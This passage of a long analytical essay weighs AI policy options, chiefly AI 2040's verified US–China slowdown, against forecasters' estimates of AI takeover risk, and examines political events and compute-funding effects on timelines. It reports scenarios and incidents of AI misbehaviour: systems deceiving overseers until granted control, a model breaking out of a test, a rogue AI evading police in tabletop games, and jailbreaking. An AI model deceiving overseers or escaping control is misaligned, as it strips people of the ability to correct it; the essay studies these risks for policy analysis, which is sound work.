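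Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the world would be no worse off than with no deal, and perhaps somewhat better off because people would have learned more about AI in the meantime. A weakened deal might also keep some of its protections. The 15% may already account for these possibilities, or it may describe only a deal that mostly survives. If it describes only a deal that mostly survives, the risk after signing is higher than 15%.

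Kokotajlo's 15% and Greenblatt's 19% may also refer to different events. Greenblatt estimated the probability of AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's "total catastrophe" could also include a permanent human dictatorship. If it does, his estimate for takeover alone is below 15%, and the two differ on takeover by more than four percentage points.

The last step of the scenario is also risky. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep making ordinary policy. Alexander reasons that the remaining dangers would then come mostly from people starting wars or breaking the deal. But if an AI had deceived everyone until that point, nobody could take the power back. In the scenario, alignment is declared a science in 2038, which leaves about two years to discover a mistake.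 Alexander says that superintelligence could wait until 2100 if the AI systems wanted more time to be sure, and that the scenario moves faster for the sake of the story.

### Whether political will causes the reduction

Advocates say that political will lowers the risk by giving researchers more time and by making companies use known safety measures.

Greenblatt's figures suggest that the second way matters a lot, because Plan D gains almost no time over Plan E yet has a much lower risk. There is also some evidence that companies leave known measures unused. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic, while a company that adopted all the best practices found in the industry would score 59%. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, thinks that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would probably deal with much of the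 problem, but he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or appetite to use.

The SaferAI scores show that companies could manage risk better without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the AI would be, because good risk management won't help much against a failure that nobody knows how to detect. Better risk management would make the most difference if the main danger is carelessness, while the years that Plan A gains matter more if alignment is extremely difficult.

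The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether time is enough. Players represent governments, companies and AI systems and try to act as those would in reality. Most of the roughly 100 games began a few months before AI automates AI research, and these usually ended with AI systems that could easily have taken over if they had tried. In about ten others, the organizers told players that the United States and China had already informally agreed to something like Plan A, and those games went much better on average.

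AI still took over in roughly two of the ten. In one that Kokotajlo described, the governments limited computing power but did not open up research. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and companies raced to superintelligence almost as unprepared as before.

The games cannot show how likely these outcomes are. The person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned, so the number of takeovers partly reflects what players already believe. The games also start after the two countries have agreed, which skips the hardest political step. They are better evidence of how an agreement could fail than of how much risk it would remove.

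More generally, Greenblatt's estimates don't isolate the effect of a policy. They are risks given each level of political will, and worlds with strong political will probably differ in other ways too. A government able to enforce a ten-year agreement would probably handle AI better than average even without one. In that case, persuading a careless government to sign the same agreement would lower the risk by less than the gap between Plan D and Plan A. But if governments only agree after a terrifying accident, Plan A will happen mostly in worlds where AI is especially hard to control, and the agreement will lower the risk by more than that gap.

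### The risk of acting too early or trusting governments too much

Some people who take superintelligence seriously still oppose strong rules now. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks governments in a hurry will write bad rules and then be unable to get rid of them. He considers the US government incompetent and self-serving enough that light regulation is safer. For instance, a law might require every model to pass a certain safety test. Companies would keep training their models to pass it long after the models had learned to recognize it, and firms that had built their business around the test would lobby to keep it.

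How much the harm from bad rules should worry someone depends on their estimate of the risk without regulation. Suppose a strong plan would remove 58% of the risk of takeover, but bad rules would add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent disaster. If someone starts at 45%, the plan removes about 26 points of risk, far more than bad rules add. If they start at 2%, it removes only about 1 point, so the same assumptions imply that regulation would increase the total risk.

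But the 58% is Greenblatt's estimate for an international agreement, and most early laws would do far less. If a law removed only a twentieth of the risk, even the person at 45% would see their risk fall by just over 2 points, and the 3 points of added risk would make it a bad law. A high p(doom) is therefore a reason to want effective rules, but not to support every rule proposed in the name of safety.

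Congress could easily repeal some of the first steps Kokotajlo proposes for the United States if they turned out to be mistakes. One would require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Others would track chips, protect whistleblowers and recruit experts into government. Open research is harder to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous method once it is public, so the objection about locking in mistakes is strongest against this part of AI 2040. Some of Kokotajlo's coauthors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, and he considers total openness perhaps the least likely part of the plan to happen.

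Other critics worry about giving governments so much power. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments would decide which algorithms are safe and what companies may do with their computing power. Kokotajlo answers that there would be no global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies where the others could see. He also thinks the ban on runaway research and the openness about training would make it much harder for a president to build an AI army in secret.

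His argument is strong if the alternative is a race that leaves one company or government far ahead, but weaker if governments start to want more than oversight. A reader who commented on AI 2040 pointed out that the scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although a president who believed in superintelligence would have little reason to leave it in private hands. In one of the tabletop games that began with an agreement, the AI systems were aligned, but the US president made himself dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping, which would count as a success in an estimate of AI takeover.

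Critics also find AI 2040 too hopeful about the United States. Alexander explains that in the scenario Americans make only good choices, while everyone else behaves realistically and cheats when it benefits them. That is a reasonable way to test whether a deal could survive Chinese cheating, but it doesn't test whether the deal could survive American mistakes, which ruined the agreement in the game with limits on computing power. Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first. Making that sacrifice at home would make its offer to China more convincing, and the rules would already be in force if AI advanced faster than the negotiations.

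### The case for a complete halt

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the main criticisms of the plan, including that it is far too slow and that it is still too fast. People who think it is too fast often want Plan S, AI 2040's name for shutting down AI development altogether.

One argument for a halt is that officials can count machines more easily than they can judge ideas. In the discussion of AI 2040, a commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training method. American officials suspect that the method makes AI more dangerous, but they have only 200 staff and other complaints to handle. By the time they object, companies in several countries have copied it. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way. In AI 2040, the deal begins about a year before superintelligence would have arrived,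 so halving the pace would add only about one year, and the plan needs about ten.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because that last year is so short only if AI systems do the research at full speed, which the deal forbids. But Kokotajlo shares the commenter's worry about the regulators. He thinks the most likely failure is that they approve something dangerous.

The commenter would rather destroy a large share of existing chips, the factories that make them and the specialized machines that print their circuits. Rebuilding all this might take 10 to 20 years, and governments would have that long to revive the agreement if it failed. The commenter also expects that a world that waited a century would be more peaceful and democratic, just as Europe is now compared with 1926, and so better able to handle AI. A milder proposal would restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms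 improve, which one supporter thinks would gain 15 to 30 years.

Another commenter thought that even this would not be enough. Someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous AI could run on ordinary hardware, which would make inspecting big data centers useless. The commenter put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98% if AI companies carry on roughly as they have, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties to stop researchers from sharing discoveries. The AI Futures Project's side replied that restrictions on speech would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was. And if American and Chinese officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret.

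Kokotajlo objects to a halt mainly because he thinks it probably wouldn't last. As examples from arms control, Alexander notes that the nuclear treaty with Iran lasted barely two years and that Russia and the United States let New START expire in 2026. He also argues that any agreement becomes harder to enforce with time, because a model that now needs an enormous data center may one day need only a university's computers. So he wants the world to finish its alignment research within a decade or two.

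A hidden project would also be more dangerous during a halt. In AI 2040's story of Chinese cheating, the secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the rest of the world has about 200 million in 2029, so the open projects easily stay ahead. If everyone else had stopped, the secret project might eventually produce the most powerful AI in the world. The supporter of destroying the factories answered that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that countries serious enough to blow up their own factories would bomb it.

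People who have drafted a treaty for a halt admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, that the United States would lose its technological lead, and that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they expect racing to be worse. Kokotajlo thinks pausing at the level of human experts would keep most of the benefits without much of the risk. Supporters of a halt doubt that anyone can hold AI at that level safely.

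| Position | What has to be true of AI | What has to be true of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules for now | Takeover is unlikely, or clear warnings will come first | They can act quickly once they have better evidence |
| AI 2040's Plan A | People can guard human-level AI and get honest research from it | They can keep a deal for about a decade and recognize dangerous systems |
| Fewer chips, slower software | Better algorithms cannot soon make up for missing chips | They can control factories and chips for decades |
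| A complete halt | Building even human-level AI is too dangerous for now | They can keep a stricter deal for much longer and find secret projects |

A pessimist can reasonably prefer a halt that will probably fail. Greenblatt estimates a 45% risk from racing and a 19% risk under Plan A. Suppose a halt would lower the risk to 5% if it lasted but return it to the racing level of 45% if it collapsed. The halt would then be safer than Plan A only if its chance of collapse were below 35%. For someone who puts the risk at 98% from racing, 90% under Plan A and 20% under a lasting halt, the halt is safer as long as its chance of collapse is below about 90%.

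The AI Futures Project's side of the discussion called destroying the chip supply "plausibly as good or better than Plan A". Kokotajlo says he would lean towards a halt if he believed governments could keep such a deal for decades. If a ten-year slowdown required simply trusting the Chinese government, he would want something faster than Plan A.

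## How political events change the odds of a strong response

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 19% under Plan A and 45% under Plan D. Plan A's lower risk reduces the overall estimate only to the extent that governments are likely to adopt it. Politicians made a lot of AI news in 2025 and 2026, but most of it should change estimates of that likelihood very little.

### A test for political news

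A forecaster might give a 10% chance that by 2030 the United States and China will both enforce limits on how fast their companies develop AI. The likelihood ratio of a political event is how many times more likely the event was in a world heading for such limits than in a world that is not. An event with a ratio of 2 would raise the forecast from 10% to 18%. A minister's speech, however alarming, should not change the forecast if the minister would have given the same speech in either world.

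Enforceable rules are usually better evidence of a government's intention to limit AI than declarations are. A government with no such intention can sign a statement about human control without giving anything up, but it has little reason to fight its own companies over a law. Still, a strictly enforceable rule may not limit the speed of AI development, as with a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans.

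### Rules with force behind them

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the administration then treated all AI regulation as bad. The administration changed course in 2026, after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Kokotajlo says officials restricted exports of Claude and stopped its deployment because they feared people could jailbreak it, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a description of the government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier.

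This order is the best evidence of political will among the events here, because the government acted quickly against a leading American company. But it concerned the release of a finished model. A company that cannot sell a model can still use it for research, and has more chips free to do so. The order is therefore stronger evidence that Washington will confront AI companies than that it will slow them down.

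The state laws are also enforceable, and they do not limit the pace of research either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks from January 2027 and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

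A company could obey all three laws while automating its research as fast as it can. The laws still justify a small increase in the estimated odds of a strong response, because limits on development would need auditors and incident reports, and these laws will start to provide both.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Sanders would probably have introduced it whether or not a strong response was likely, since a senator can introduce a bill without persuading anyone else. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize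 Today's AI* (November 2026). A committee vote on that ban would be much better evidence of a strong response than the original bill.

### Letters, summits and declarations

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development (Hamamoto, *What Is AI 2040?*, 2026). The letter does not oblige anyone to slow down, but Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he found it very encouraging because OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to race until recently and had now more or less endorsed it.

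The companies risked little by endorsing a limit on everyone, since it would not make any of them fall behind the others. The endorsement may still be sincere, because a company that would never slow down alone might welcome a rule that also slows its rivals. The companies' support makes it harder for lawmakers to argue that the industry would never accept such a rule.

In September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither country accepted a limit, but the dialogue gives their officials a reason to keep meeting. The November talks in Shenzhen added less. Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury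 Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026), so a violation would be hard to establish.

China's willingness to talk about AI is mildly encouraging, because it refused even to discuss limits on its growing nuclear arsenal before Xi and Trump's May summit, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). But the defense think tank NIPP (2026) argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and chips, and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. China is therefore likely to make friendly statements whether or not it would accept limits. Letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data center would be much stronger evidence that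 it would accept them.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A declaration this loose, without the two countries that matter most, should not change the estimate.

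Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Neither request is binding, though Burnham can pursue his through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which would delay the rules his own government could pass.

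The ratios below are rough judgments, and each row starts again from 10%.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order against Claude | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | 1.2 | 11.8% |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 1.05 | 10.4% |
| Employees' letter, with company support | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| November remarks in Shenzhen | 1.05 | 10.4% |
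| Paris Call | 1 | 10% |
| British and UN calls | 1.05 | 10.4% |

Multiplying all these ratios together would raise the estimate to 28%, which is too high. Several of the events probably had the same causes, including the summer's AI accidents, so the later ones were partly predictable from the earlier ones. The list also omits events that did not happen, such as a federal law or a first inspection. If Washington and Beijing were heading for binding limits by 2030, one of these might have happened by now, so their absence should lower the estimate a little. An estimate of about 15–18% is easier to defend.

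### Talk, opinion and votes

One simple measure of political will is the number of US legislators who publicly discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Kokotajlo said in July that various senators and members of Congress were doing so, and that the public was gradually taking the subject more seriously. A rising count matters because legislators will not vote to solve a problem they have never heard of. But talking is easy, and one committee chair who schedules a vote matters more than ten legislators who mention the risk in interviews.

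Hearings should be interpreted with the same caution. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on September 30 to the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. He cited estimates that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research, and proposed cutting this to around 10%. That would be a real limit, and few senators would have listened to the proposal a few years ago. But judging by its name, the subcommittee is an unlikely place for such a law to begin.

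In the polls described earlier, 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The second figure is more useful for predicting what Congress will do, because a senator who votes against a popular AI law will lose few supporters if almost none of them choose a candidate over AI policy.

In the AI 2040 scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election. If that happens, strong action becomes much more likely, though not necessarily Plan A, the response AI 2040 recommends. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected candidates to compete to offer the simplest solution, and thought a government takeover of the AI companies would beat a complicated deal with China. The reader also pointed out that the United States once banned alcohol outright. Rising public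 concern should therefore raise forecasters' estimates of the odds of drastic action in general more than their estimates of the odds of Plan A.

### Why a warning may not lead to action

The government responded quickly to Mythos partly because the danger was familiar. Officials feared that the wrong people would get a powerful tool, and they already had export controls for that. The Hugging Face incident was a different kind of problem, because nobody had sold or stolen the OpenAI model that broke out of its test. The incident contributed to the employees' letter and a lot of discussion, but none of the measures described above would stop a company from running a similar test on a more capable model.

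The company involved in an accident also controls most of the information about it. Kokotajlo complained in early August that OpenAI was releasing details of the attack a few at a time, while the public was still waiting for independent reports from METR and Redwood Research. By the time such reports arrive, public attention may have moved on. The new state laws on incident reporting should help, although a report to a state regulator provides much less information than the open research records Kokotajlo wants.

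Governments may also act too late. In the AI Futures Project's tabletop games, the United States and China quite often agreed to unplug their data centers, but usually only after something like the escape of a superintelligent AI. Three or four games ended in much the same way, with most data centers off and an international group planning a careful restart. Meanwhile, the rogue AI that had prompted the agreement moved between collections of laptops to avoid the police, and at least one government ran a secret project on smuggled chips.

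Players sometimes ignored even very clear warnings. In one game, AI systems at several companies told everyone they could that they probably could not align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, for fear that a rival would win. The games cannot show how often this would happen, but they illustrate a real problem. When one company gets a frightening result, its rivals also learn from it how powerful the next model might be.

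A warning can also provoke the wrong response. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a member of the AI 2040 team argues that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly run can use up the political will for a better one while computing power accumulates. The writer estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power that make no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates, officials who panic and choose the crude limits would still raise the chance of a great future, but only by 40% as much as a well-executed Plan A would.

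### The odds of adopting Plan A

Hamamoto reproduces a table from a supplement to AI 2040. The table gives the range of five authors' odds for each plan and Lifland's estimates of how each would turn out. Plan C+ is a version of Plan C that gains time through domestic regulation as well as the leading company's restraint.

| Plan | Authors' odds that it happens | Chance of avoiding AI takeover (Lifland) |
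|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C: leading company uses up its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% |

80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)", which is a broader event than Plan A and so should be more probable. The 3–15% range is the better figure for Plan A itself. It also fits Kokotajlo's original estimate of 15%, which puts him at the optimistic end of the group.

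In an August 3 interview for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20% after the Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo did not dispute this. He had said earlier in the interview that racing seemed less likely because the employees' letter and the companies' support for it amounted to a rejection of Plan D. The accident itself probably mattered too, because he expects China to take loss of control more seriously as it sees more examples like it.

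The modest increase for Plan A implies that Kokotajlo considered July's events only about 1.24 times as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in other worlds. Plan D lost ten points, but Plan A gained only three. If the other seven went to Plan C+, then by Lifland's estimates the two shifts each lower the overall risk of takeover by 1.4 points (0.03 × 47 for Plan A and 0.07 × 20 for Plan C+), so a forecaster who watches only for an international deal would miss half the improvement.

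Even so, the incident may not have made the world safer. Kokotajlo called it a more egregious example of misalignment than he had expected by 2026. If a forecaster also raised the risk under every plan by three points because of it, the overall estimate would be slightly worse than before the incident.

### What a small chance of adoption is worth

By Greenblatt's figures, replacing Plan D with Plan A cuts the risk by 26 percentage points. A 10% chance of Plan A therefore lowers the overall risk by 2.6 points (0.10 × 26), a 3% chance by 0.8, and a 15% chance by 3.9. This assumes the world would otherwise get Plan D. If the alternative is better, such as Plan C+, Plan A reduces the risk by less.

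The same chance of adopting Plan A raises a pessimist's estimate of a safe outcome more than an optimist's. Kokotajlo gives only a 10% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while none of the authors gives less than 70% under Plan A. A 10% chance of adopting Plan A instead of Plan D therefore raises his estimate by at least 6 percentage points.

A deal might also fail after both countries sign it. Friedman cites a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. A deal that stays in force could also go wrong. A defender of the plan concedes in *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* that the two governments might start with Plan A and switch to a more authoritarian version, though the alternatives have the same weakness.

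The danger that a deal fails is easy to count twice. If the 19% risk assumes the deal lasts, and a failed deal returns the risk to 45%, a deal cuts the risk by about 13.5 points on average, and a 10% chance of adoption cuts it by only 1.4. If the 19% already includes failed deals, the 2.6-point figure is correct.

The second reading is more likely. According to Hamamoto, the supplement's estimates assume that governments attempt each plan from early 2029, and they cover good and bad implementations. An attempt that collapses in 2034 would therefore count. Greenblatt's 19% takeover risk matches the top of the authors' range for Plan A, a 70–81% chance of avoiding takeover. Lifland also gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future, while his colleague gives a well-executed version 95%. The two may simply disagree, but a gap that large suggests that Lifland was including many failed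 attempts.

Forecasters can check this reading against their own views. By the same reasoning as for Kokotajlo's 15%, a total risk of 19% means the risk after a failure cannot average more than about 40%. If it averages 30%, the risk under a successful deal is about 9%. Anyone who thinks a collapse would be more dangerous than never signing, because of the computing power accumulated by then, would need a figure above 19%.

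No author's estimate in the supplement implies a takeover risk below 19%, so Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A probably applies to a deal that mostly holds.

### Friedman's objection

Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but he denies that this fear would lead to a deal both would sign and keep. They would still have to settle who keeps the lead, who sees the most advanced research, and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A would attract China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

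A simple model helps show when he is right. Suppose each government cares only about its share of influence over the future, and values a catastrophe at zero. The United States expects a 75% share if it races and survives, while China, also optimistic, expects 50%. A government that takes the danger seriously believes that racing carries a 45% risk of catastrophe and a deal 19%, while a government that does not believes the two are equally risky. With these invented shares, the United States would accept any deal that gave it more than 51% if it took the danger seriously (0.55 × 0.75 ÷ 0.81), leaving up to 49% for China.

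| Who takes the danger seriously | Least China would accept | Most the US would concede | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 25% | No |
| Only China | 34% | 25% | No |
| Only the US | 50% | 49% | No, but only just |
| Both | 34% | 49% | Yes |

Danger can therefore lead to a bargain, but only if both governments believe the danger is real. Kokotajlo agrees that this shared belief is missing at present. He thinks Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. He expects them to want a deal if they come to understand the risk, or if they realize that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI that the Party controls to better AI that foreigners can inspect.

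Kokotajlo's other arguments don't depend on loss of control. He thinks a race could lead to a world war, or let a president or chief executive become a dictator, so nearly everyone has a reason to want a deal. This is persuasive about ordinary citizens but less so about the few people who would negotiate. He partly admits this, saying that a president or the head of an AI company might be tempted to race and take control of the result. He also thinks the United States is probably the less likely of the two to want a deal, because it is ahead.

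The second half of Friedman's objection is that inspectors can discover that a country has broken its promises, but can't give it a reason to keep them as technology and leaders change. In the model, suppose the two governments agree on 40% for China. If China's chips then improve so much that it expects 65% from a race, it will want at least 44% and may threaten to leave the deal.

Part of Kokotajlo's answer is that the terms would keep changing. He compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials bargained constantly while spying on each other. In the example, if the United States now expected only 35% from a race, it would gladly concede the extra four points. The other part is the plan to destroy new data centers if the deal fails. A country that left would lose the chips it had gained since signing, so each year it would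 have more to lose by leaving. But it would keep any new algorithms and experts. Friedman also fears that data centers designed to be easy to destroy would tempt someone to strike first during a false alarm.

He also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. China can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure about military work. The United States has better auditors and courts but much less power to command private companies, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The order against Claude slightly weakens his argument about the United States, since officials acted faster than most people thought possible. But stopping one product takes far less authority than running an inspection system for ten years under several presidents.

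Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and limited visits to civilian data centers. Even supporters of a much stricter treaty propose building up to it in stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that its agreement "is not going to be implemented tomorrow". Greenblatt thinks a partial or clumsy version of Plan A would still be useful and could lead to a better one.

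The diplomacy of late 2026 looks more like Friedman's list than AI 2040. The September incident channel resembles a hotline, and the November talks were about human control of military decisions. This progress is modest and may be too slow. If AI automates its own research in 2027 or 2028, as Kokotajlo expects, governments that begin with hotlines will have very little time to move on to inspections.

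## How money changes both the timetable and the safeguards

Investors' money buys chips and electricity, which bring advanced AI closer. Investors also expect growth, which can change how much a company spends on safety, how long it will hold back a model and what it asks of lawmakers. Money can therefore change both the weights in Clara's sum and the chance of safety in each situation.

### From investment to the arrival date

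AI companies use their chips mainly to train models, run experiments and serve customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Neither company can sustain this growth for long. Three more years of quadrupling would raise Anthropic's annual spending from about $40 billion to $2.6 trillion.

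Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what happens to METR's time horizons when this growth slows. In their model, an AI's horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing power. Horizons and computing power both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Together these assumptions imply that

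growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power

where c is a constant. If computing power grows half as fast, so do horizons. OpenAI's own projections had its growth slowing from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model's date for a one-month horizon moved from 2029 to 2033. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time instead of half the time, the delay was seven years, because more of the progress would have to happen after the slowdown began.

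Those dates are already outdated because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling time in the data, but the formula is still useful. Suppose a company's computing power quadruples every year, its AI's horizon doubles every four months, and some milestone needs a horizon 64 times as long as today's. Reaching it takes six doublings, or two years. If investors invest less and computing power only doubles each year, its exponential growth rate is halved, so each doubling of the horizon takes eight months and the milestone is four years away.

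The slowdown would probably not start at once, because chips that the company has already ordered would keep arriving. If it started after a year, the first three doublings would still take one year, and the next three would take two. A milestone three doublings away would not be delayed. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own research in 2027 should therefore change their dates very little if funding dries up next year.

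The model assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress on algorithms, so it rules out what Kokotajlo expects, an AI that speeds up its own research without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues also used different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to check whether horizons rise with training compute as the model predicts. The fit was good, but the check covered only two families of models, and the trend flattened slightly at the top. When they allowed for the flattening, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

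Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project instead estimated the effect of a sudden cut. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose that companies limit research that makes AI more capable to 15% of their computing power from January 2027, which they roughly estimate would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This is plausible because the company in their example starts at 64%, so the cap would divide its research compute by 4.3, and a company that quadruples its computing power every year would need just over a year to make that up. A single cut delays every milestone by about the same amount, whereas slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones.

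### Kaplan on algorithms

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that better algorithms account for most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. His co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the same day that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and most outsiders had guessed that Anthropic used far more computation.

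A run of that size is cheap by industry standards. It would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at 40% of their top speed, and renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. Anthropic spends around 70 times as much on computing every quarter, so most of that money must go to experiments, serving customers and a few larger models.

Some of Kaplan's evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 was better than all three at predicting text but scored only 137. The gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Reinforcement learning also uses computing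 power, so these results are stronger evidence against the need for a larger first stage than against the need for computing power.

Kaplan's statement would greatly weaken the link between money and dates if companies could find better algorithms without more chips. Kaplan doesn't claim they can, and still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In the example with six doublings, suppose algorithms produce three quarters of the growth in horizons. If algorithms would improve just as fast without extra chips, halving the growth of computing power delays the milestone by only three and a half months. If they depend on experiments as much as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the delay is still two years. Kaplan's statement supports the three-quarters figure, but doesn't establish which delay is closer to the truth.

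The truth is probably in between. METR's researchers expected in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that limits on computing power would slow horizons somewhat, and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula of Greenblatt's to relate the two:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

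Halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and doubling the labor would more than make up for it. But when AI systems do the labor, that labor also runs on chips, so a company short of money might lose some labor as well as some research compute.

Tadepalli also argues that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%, because Anthropic was buying more research compute at the same time. If AI caused half of it, AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.4x instead of the 1.7x used in the November forecasts. The dates in those forecasts would be somewhat too early, and a shortage of money would cause a longer delay than they imply. But the effects of AI and added compute are hard to separate, because a company has more reason to buy chips once AI makes its researchers more productive.

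Some improvements that look like better algorithms depend on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A company that never did the larger run would hardly benefit. He thinks this is only a small obstacle to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of their runs changes little in that time.

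Kaplan's statement may matter more for politics than for dates, because it suggests that efficient algorithms are a more immediate threat to Plan A's inspections. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) raises the concern that unmonitored chips could soon be enough to train dangerous AI. A commenter replied that the word "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more computing power. The concern is still reasonable, since the secret Chinese project in AI 2040, with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The project would also need the algorithms, which Plan A would publish.

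### What companies have done under financial pressure

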